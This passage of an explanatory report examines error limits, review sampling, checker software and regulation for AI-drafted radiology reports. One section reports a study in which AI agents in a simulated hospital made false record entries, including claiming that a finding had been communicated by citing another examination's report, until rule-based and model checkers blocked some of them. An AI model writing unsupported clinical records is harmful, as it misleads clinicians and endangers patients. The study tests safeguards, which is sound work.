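Mainz and colleagues argue that less accurate software can be the better choice if it is faster or frees money for other care. They give an invented example about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors misdiagnose 10 of 100 patients, and software misdiagnoses 20. The doctors miss 5 cases of sepsis, and the software misses 10. But the doctors take longer, and another 10 patients die because their sepsis is correctly diagnosed too late to treat. In total, 15 patients die with the doctors and 10 with the software.

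The argument works only if delay is dangerous and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Antibiotics are usually fairly safe for a patient without sepsis, but surgery for a tumour that does not exist is not.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for using an unchecked draft. If radiologists' reports have a critical error rate of 3.0% but take three days, and drafts have a rate of 4.6% but arrive at once, the drafts do less harm when the delay would seriously harm more than 1.6% of patients. This assumes that a harmful delay and a critical error are equally bad. A three-day wait would presumably seriously harm far fewer than 1.6% of outpatients with sore knees, but the share could be higher for emergency patients if no radiologist is available.

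Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether slightly less accurate software might be worthwhile if it relieves overworked staff. They answer that AI should "not necessarily" have a lower acceptable error rate, provided it keeps to reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments.

One objection is that the patients affected by the additional errors may not be the ones who benefit. Mainz and colleagues themselves give the example of accepting less accurate diagnosis of stomach cancer to fund better treatment of broken ankles. Many people would think this unfair even if total health improved. Their argument is more convincing when the savings go towards treating diseases at least as serious as those diagnosed less accurately.

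The AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* warns that widening access through unsupervised AI could lower the standard of care and leave it unclear who is responsible. Long waits also result partly from staffing decisions. If hospitals can use those waits to justify less accurate reports, they have less reason to hire radiologists.

Many families say they would wait for an accurate result. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 79% of 146 respondents said they didn't care how long a scan result took as long as it was as accurate as possible. But 58% also said they didn't mind who or what read the scan and just wanted a quick result, so many must have agreed with both statements. Neither statement covered the harm a delay could cause.

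Hospitals can sometimes have a report that is both fast and accurate. A doctor could see a draft of an urgent report immediately, clearly marked as unchecked, and a radiologist could correct it later, as already happens with residents' overnight reports. The draft's errors would then matter mainly in the hours before the correction.

### Checked drafts and unchecked reports

When nobody checks a draft, d and n are both zero and the residual error rate is simply e. The draft itself then has to be as accurate as a radiologist's report. A checked draft can have more errors, up to

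e = (h − n) / (1 − d)

With h at 3.0%, n at 0.5% and half of the errors caught, e can be as high as 5.0%.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI programs working alone with radiologists who could see the programs' results. The programs missed 45 of about 1,100 brain bleeds on head CTs (4.1%), while the radiologists missed 12 (1.1%). The programs also raised false alarms on 12.7% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.2% for the radiologists. A hospital could reasonably accept the programs as an aid but not let them report alone.

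Radiology organisations have long been wary of unchecked reports. In *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, Ridley reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America once asked the FDA to delay creating an approval route for autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal scans. Brady and colleagues say autonomous systems carry more risk and need correspondingly more monitoring.

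Software in Europe may now issue unchecked reports for one narrow task. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, the company Vara received certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast-screening examinations in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. Software that only reports mammograms as normal can't report a tumour that isn't there, so the limit that matters is the one on missed cancers.

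A more lenient limit for checked drafts is risky because the check may become a formality. If radiologists come to catch only 20% of errors instead of 50%, drafts with an error rate of 5.0% lead to final reports with a rate of 4.0%. The limit should therefore apply to the final report, and the department should calculate the draft's limit from a detection rate it has measured itself.

The two uses can also overlap. The Copenhagen software was designed to assist a reader, but the hospital used it to direct patients to treatment without immediate supervision, and a specialist read the X-rays only hours or days later. The stricter limit for unchecked reports should have applied until then.

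### Why one percentage doesn't work

Suppose a regulator required that no more than 3% of final reports contain a serious error. Mayo's radiologists would just pass, but Seoul's, at 13.9%, would fail. AIRead would also fail, at 5.3%, even though it had a much lower rate than the Seoul radiologists on the same patients. Huang and colleagues describe a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of machine reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. Both would be far over the limit if it covered every missed finding.

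A change in patients can make the same reader exceed the error limit. For example, a radiologist might make a serious error on 10% of abnormal X-rays and 0.5% of normal ones, and a model might make 20% more errors than the radiologist on both.

| | Clinic, 10% abnormal | Emergency department, 60% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Model | 1.7% | 7.4% |

With a 3% limit, the model would pass at the clinic, where it is worse than the radiologist, and both would fail in the emergency department. A hospital could also meet the limit by sending its difficult cases elsewhere.

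The choice of reviewers also matters. At Mayo, residents and senior radiologists accepted a similar share of reports unchanged, but residents classed more of the faulty ones as critical. The same department might therefore fail with residents as reviewers but pass with senior radiologists.

A relative limit avoids much of this, because the same reviewers judge both sets of reports on the same patients. In the example above, the model makes 20% more errors than the radiologist at both sites. But even a relative result depends somewhat on who judges the reports. Mayo's senior radiologists saw a bigger gap between the original and machine-written reports than residents did.

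### A separate limit for each dangerous finding

An overall comparison with radiologists can still hide a dangerous weakness. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a pneumothorax.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumothoraces | 10 | 30 |
| Other serious errors | 290 | 220 |
| All serious errors | 300 (3.0%) | 250 (2.5%) |

The drafts reduce serious errors by a sixth, but three times as many patients go home with an undetected pneumothorax. A hospital could prevent this by listing the findings that need urgent action, such as pneumothorax, free air in the abdomen, a misplaced breathing tube and a brain bleed. For each finding, radiologists should miss no larger a share of cases in their final reports when they start from drafts than when they work alone. A similar limit on false alarms would stop a developer from meeting the limit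 on missed cases by making the drafts report a pneumothorax whenever there is doubt.

This approach is easier to defend to a patient. A hospital can't honestly promise that a report will be right, but it can say that using the software didn't make a missed brain bleed more likely. The approach also doesn't require the hospital to decide how to weigh a missed bleed against an invented cyst.

It still leaves some patients unprotected:

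- **Patients whose disease everyone misses.** In Seoul, no model found any of the ten cases of miliary nodules. If a hospital's radiologists also miss such cases, a model that never detects them would still meet the limit.
- **Patients at hospitals with poor reporting.** A relative limit is most lenient where radiologists make the most mistakes. Mainz and colleagues accept that patients may be owed some minimum accuracy whatever the alternative, and a fixed minimum for a few findings would provide that.
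- **Patients with rare or unlisted conditions.** A hospital may see too few cases of free air to tell whether it has met the limit, and no list covers every dangerous disease.
- **Patients unlike those in the training data.** Brady and colleagues warn that AI is more likely to be biased when its training data don't represent the people it is used on. A model could match radiologists on average and do much worse for children or for patients with unusual anatomy.

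The comparison may also weaken with time. Once nearly every radiologist starts from a draft, a hospital will have few unaided reports to compare against. If radiologists' unaided skills decline, the limit will become easier to meet even though the reports are no better.

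## How should a department monitor machine-written reports?

To find out how many errors its final reports contain, a department needs radiologists to re-read a random sample of the scans without seeing the reports first. Logs of how radiologists edit drafts are much easier to collect, but they miss every mistake that nobody noticed. Software can find some of those mistakes, though many of its warnings are false and it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the draft.

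### Why edit logs aren't enough

Suppose two departments use the same model, and 46 of every 1,000 drafts contain a critical error. Radiologists catch 80% of these errors in one department and 20% in the other.

| | Careful department | Hurried department |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a critical error | 46 | 46 |
| Corrections in the edit log | 37 | 9 |
| Errors left in final reports | 9 | 37 |

The hurried department's patients get four times as many faulty reports, but a manager who saw only the logs would think that department had the better model.

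An edit log shows the same kind of entry whether a radiologist wrongly deletes a real finding or correctly removes an invented one. The logs are still worth keeping as an early warning. If radiologists suddenly start deleting "small effusion" from one draft in ten, something has probably changed in the model or the scanners.

### A monitoring programme

1. Save each draft exactly as the software wrote it, alongside the signed report. Record the model version, the images and history it received, and whether the radiologist opened the draft before the images.
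2. Have a computer pick final reports at random every month, including some that radiologists wrote without a draft. A reviewer interprets the images and notes the findings before opening the report, without knowing who signed it or whether it started as a draft. The reviewer later grades the original draft as a separate item.
3. Add a separate sample of patients who turned out to have a dangerous finding, such as a pneumothorax or free air in the abdomen.
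4. Have two radiologists independently grade how much each error could affect the patient, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Test each new version of the model before radiologists start using it, then repeat the review of final reports.

Grading both the draft and the signed report shows where errors come from. Suppose reviewers examine 2,200 reports and find serious errors in 100 of the drafts. The radiologists had corrected 55 of those drafts, signed the other 45 with the errors still in them, and added serious errors to 10 drafts that had none. The draft error rate is then 4.5%, the detection rate 55%, and the residual error rate, which counts serious errors in signed reports, 2.5%. If the residual rate later rises, the department can see whether the drafts or the checking got worse.

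To compare reports written with and without drafts, a department can withhold the software's draft from a random 10% of examinations. This is better than using reports from before it bought the software, because its patients and staff will change over time. Withholding drafts takes some extra time, but it keeps a fair comparison available for as long as the software is in use and gives radiologists regular practice at reading without help.

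The department should build its targeted sample of dangerous cases from later evidence of a pneumothorax, such as a CT scan the next day, a chest drain or a return visit to the emergency department. Searching the signed reports for "pneumothorax" finds only the cases that somebody noticed. Cases found from later evidence will tend to be more serious, so the sample is better for comparing reports written with and without machine drafts than for estimating how many pneumothoraces the department misses overall.

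The results of the two samples also have to stay separate. Suppose 10% of a department's reports are high-risk and 12% of those contain an error, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.0%. If reviewers checked equal numbers of each kind and pooled the results, they would get 7%.

One reviewer's grade of a problem's severity isn't reliable enough. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, two radiologists judged whether software had correctly graded the severity of problems in 45 reports, and they disagreed with each other on 15. Agreeing on a written scale with examples before the review starts should help reviewers grade more consistently.

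To test an update, the department can run the old and new versions on the same stored images. Reviewers need to judge only the drafts that differ in substance, because errors that both versions make don't affect the comparison. This test shows whether the drafts have improved, but not how radiologists will respond to them. If the new drafts are more persuasive, radiologists may catch fewer of their mistakes, so the department also has to restart its review of final reports.

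### How many reports are enough?

Suppose a department reviews 300 reports and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n reports is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of reports contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample less likely. In general, after n reports with no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a department would need to review about 3,000 reports and find no serious errors.

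It takes many more reports to tell two similar rates apart. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For the Mayo Clinic's critical error rates of 3.0% and 4.6%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0439) / 0.016² ≈ 2,200

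The table shows how quickly the number grows as the difference shrinks.

| Rates to tell apart | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3.0% and 6.0% | 750 |
| 1.2% and 3.1% (Mayo's confirmed errors) | 910 |
| 3.0% and 4.6% | 2,200 |
| 3.0% and 3.5% | 19,700 |

Most departments will never be able to detect a rise in faulty reports from 3.0% to 3.5%, even though it would mean 500 more in every 100,000.

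The formula assumes that reports are independent, but reports by the same radiologist tend to be similar. If each radiologist contributes k reports and the correlation between errors in the same radiologist's reports is ρ, the department needs about 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many reports. With 100 reports from each radiologist, a correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the number needed. Withholding drafts at random reduces this problem, because each radiologist then works both with and without them.

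Testing an update on stored images takes fewer reports. The number of images needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

where D is the share of images on which only one of the two versions makes a serious error. Suppose the old version's error rate is 3.0%, the new one's is 4.6%, and they share errors on 2.0% of images. Then D is 1.0% + 2.6%, or 3.6%, and the test needs about 1,100 images.

For dangerous findings, the department has to count cases of the disease instead of reports. To tell a 10% miss rate for pneumothorax from a 30% one, it needs about 60 patients with a pneumothorax in each group. If 1% of X-rays show one, a random sample would need about 6,000 X-rays per group to include that many, so the targeted sample is necessary.

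A department that reviews 200 reports a month would take 11 months to review 2,200. It could test each month's result to catch a serious problem sooner, but testing at 5% significance would give it a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A higher threshold works better. If the usual error rate is 3%, reviewers should find about six errors a month. An alarm set at 13 or more errors in a month would go off falsely in about one year in ten. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the alarm would have about a four in five chance of going off within three months.

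Reviewing 2,200 reports in each of two groups would take about 220 hours at three minutes per X-ray, not counting the time to grade severity. CT scans would take several times longer. Small hospitals could share the work by pooling results for the same version of a model, if they use the same definitions.

### Software that picks reports for review

A checking program could help reviewers find errors more efficiently by directing them to suspicious reports. As with the lung-nodule flags described earlier, the share of its warnings that are correct depends largely on how common errors are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 reports contain an error, and the program has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%.

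| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 495 | 580 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,405 | 9,420 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 580 flags, or about 15%, are right. This share is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Reviewers would still find 85 errors by reading the 580 flagged reports, whereas 580 random reports would contain about six. But if half of the reports had errors, as in many published tests, 94% of the same software's flags would be correct. A department that relied on such a test would get far more false alarms than it expected.

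DeepSeek-R1, the text checker from the Chinese study described earlier, shows the same drop. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 91.5% of its flags were right when researchers had planted errors in half of the reports. On real reports that senior doctors had not yet reviewed, only 56.5% of its 207 flags were right, and another 17 pointed to changes that might have made the report clearer.

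Other checkers have had very different results on real reports:

| Checker | Reports | Flagged | Flags that radiologists confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 800 | 207 (26%) | 57% |
| One-step checker, text only | 1,000 | 192 (19%) | 6% |
| Three-step checker, text only | 1,000 | 88 (9%) | 16% |
| Two models that had to agree, text only | 55,339 | 606 (1%) | 50% of a sample of 200 |
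| Second reader that also analyses the image | 25,104 | 5,289 (21%) | 0.7% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the checkers, because the studies counted different things as errors. The DeepSeek-R1 study counted spelling mistakes in unreviewed reports, while the study of the image-reading software counted only missed findings that could harm the patient.

*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the one-step and three-step checkers in the table. In the three-step version, a small model first removes dates, headers and other text that tends to cause false alarms. A stronger model then lists possible errors, and a separate pass re-examines each one and drops those that a radiologist would consider normal reporting. The three-step version raised fewer than half as many flags as the one-step version and found 14 true errors, compared with 12.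 If a human review costs $3 per report, the total cost per error found fell from about $49 to $19.

The study also illustrates an easy mistake in choosing a sample size. The researchers calculated that they needed 716 reports to detect a rise in positive predictive value from 6% to 12%. But positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, so they needed about 716 flags, and the two checkers together produced only 280. They still found a clear difference because the improvement was larger than they had planned for.

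Requiring two models to agree before flagging an error cuts false alarms, but it also discards any real error that only one of them noticed. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025), two models independently checked chest X-ray reports from a New York hospital, and the researchers kept only reports in which both models found the same type of error. Two radiologists then reviewed 200 of these reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 (50%), and at least one confirmed it in 163 (82%), so the measured accuracy depends on whether one radiologist's agreement is enough.

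The text-only checkers can't find a tumour that the report never mentions. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested software that also reads the image. It analysed chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, extracted the findings from the signed reports and flagged any important finding that appeared only in its own analysis.

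A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed all 5,289 flagged cases and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant misses: 25 nodules or masses, 6 pneumothoraces and 4 areas of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). One patient with ovarian cancer had an X-ray reported as normal, but the software marked a spot on it that turned out to be a metastasis.

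That is about 150 flags for each confirmed miss, but the company's radiologist dismissed most of the false ones at a glance and reviewed all 5,289 in less than five hours, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. Many false flags came from vague wording. If a report described a patient's tumours only as "known extensive disease", the software could treat each tumour as a missed finding. Machine-written drafts usually list findings in full, so they might cause fewer false flags of this kind.

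The 35 misses amount to 0.14% of the X-rays, but this is only a lower bound on the hospitals' error rate. The software looked for only a few kinds of finding, and the radiologist who reviewed its flags spent an average of three seconds on each and may have dismissed some real misses. No reviewer saw findings that both the software and the original radiologist overlooked.

### Can software judge whether a correction is right?

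A checker would be more useful if it could tell a dangerous discrepancy from a trivial one. In *RADAR*, Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this, using real corrections instead of planted errors. They took 50 emergency CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a Seattle hospital, along with the trainees' drafts and the senior radiologists' final reports. They turned each difference between the draft and the final report into a proposed edit to the draft. The models had to use the images to decide whether the edit was right, how serious the underlying problem was, and whether the edit was a correction, an addition or a clarification.

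The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got all three answers right for 40% of the real edits, but a program could have scored at least 35% without using the images. It would only have had to answer every time that the edit was right, negligible in importance and an addition to the report, as most real edits were. On a harder test that mixed in plausible but wrong edits, the best score was 34%. Severity was the hardest part to judge.

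Newer models may do better. But RADAR gives the model a specific edit to judge, whereas a checker must also find the problem. Its real edits came from discrepancies that the senior radiologists had noticed, so the test contains little about errors that both doctors missed.

### When a checker makes the same mistakes as the model

The formula for two readers who share blind spots also applies to software. Suppose the drafting model and the checker each miss 20% of findings, and their misses have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible if they are versions of the same model. The checker then catches only 8% of the findings the draft omits. The department would see very few flags and might conclude that the drafts were excellent.

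Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* that some errors remain even with a different and stronger checker. They tested six AI agents, programs that look up records and write entries themselves, in a simulated German hospital. The agents' tasks included recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding and preparing notes for cancer meetings. Most scenarios also had a version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

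| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Plus fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Plus fixed rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |

The fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right examination. In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctor. An agent tried to note in the CT's record that someone had communicated a finding, but that finding came from the previous day's X-ray. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. A similar rule could also catch a draft that compares the image with a scan the software never received.

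The rules and the checker together prevented about a third of the serious errors. When a misleading document was present, 17.4% of attempts still ended in a serious error. Agents had usually opened the misleading document and often cited it as their source, so a wrong entry could look well supported. For the two agents tested with a larger model as the checker, errors did not fall further. Only 32% of the blocked actions would have been errors. The study used invented cases without images, so its error rates don't apply to drafted reports, but it suggests that hospitals can't solve the problem just by buying a more powerful checker.

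A checker whose design and training data differ from the drafting model's should miss fewer of the same findings. The department can test this on its targeted sample by taking the findings that the draft missed and counting how many the checker caught.

Departments should therefore use checkers to select additional reports for review, never to exempt unflagged ones. The random sample has to include unflagged reports because it is the main way to find errors that the drafting model, the radiologist and the checker all missed. In the worked example above, only 15 of the 9,420 unflagged reports had an error, so a sample of a few hundred unflagged reports would usually contain no errors. To measure how often the checker fails, the department would need to plant known errors or use its targeted sample.

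### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

The FDA has not yet decided how it wants companies to monitor medical devices that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments by 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists monitoring after sale among the paper's main topics, but states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper's options include regular retesting and having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, an approach close to the programme described here.

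The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in April 2026, MedTech Dive reported. The draft says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. A manufacturer can monitor its model in many hospitals, but it can't tell how carefully one hospital's radiologists check the model's draft reports unless the hospital shares its final reports and reviews.

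The European Union's AI Act also requires hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, which covers most diagnostic software. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The law as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. A department running the programme above would need to keep logs for longer than six months, because collecting 2,200 reports takes 11 months.

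In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to hold regular meetings where radiologists learn from discrepancies. Like peer learning, these meetings would be a good way to discuss a model's typical mistakes, but they can't be used to measure its error rate.

The American College of Radiology has given the most detailed advice. Its council approved a set of recommendations for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, as the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) announced. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that each practice:

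- set up a group that includes a radiologist to oversee its AI
- keep a list of the software and versions in use
- test new software on local data, against targets agreed in advance
- monitor accuracy continuously, including in groups such as children
- log when radiologists accept, reject or override the software's output
- decide who has the authority to switch it off
- retrain users after every new version

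It also recommends additional oversight for AI that the FDA does not regulate, including generative models. The document states that practices and radiologists are responsible for the care they give with AI, but it is not a legal standard of care. It lets each practice choose its sample sizes and does not call for blinded review of a random sample. A department could follow the logging advice closely and still not know how many errors its radiologists had missed.

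The American College of Radiology also recommends comparing results with other hospitals through a registry such as its own Assess-AI, launched in 2024. Hospitals submit the software's results and the matching radiology reports, with patients' identities removed. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry measures how often the software agreed with the radiologist. The registry covers uses such as detecting brain bleeds, pneumothorax and misplaced tubes. Report drafting is not on the published list of uses, but the college's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* describes work to extend the registry to drafting models.

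That extension will need a different comparison. When software only flags a finding, the radiologist's report is a partly independent check on it. But when the report started as the software's draft, any mistake the radiologist missed is in both texts, and the registry would count it as agreement. Hospitals could avoid this by also submitting the findings that blinded reviewers recorded before opening the report.
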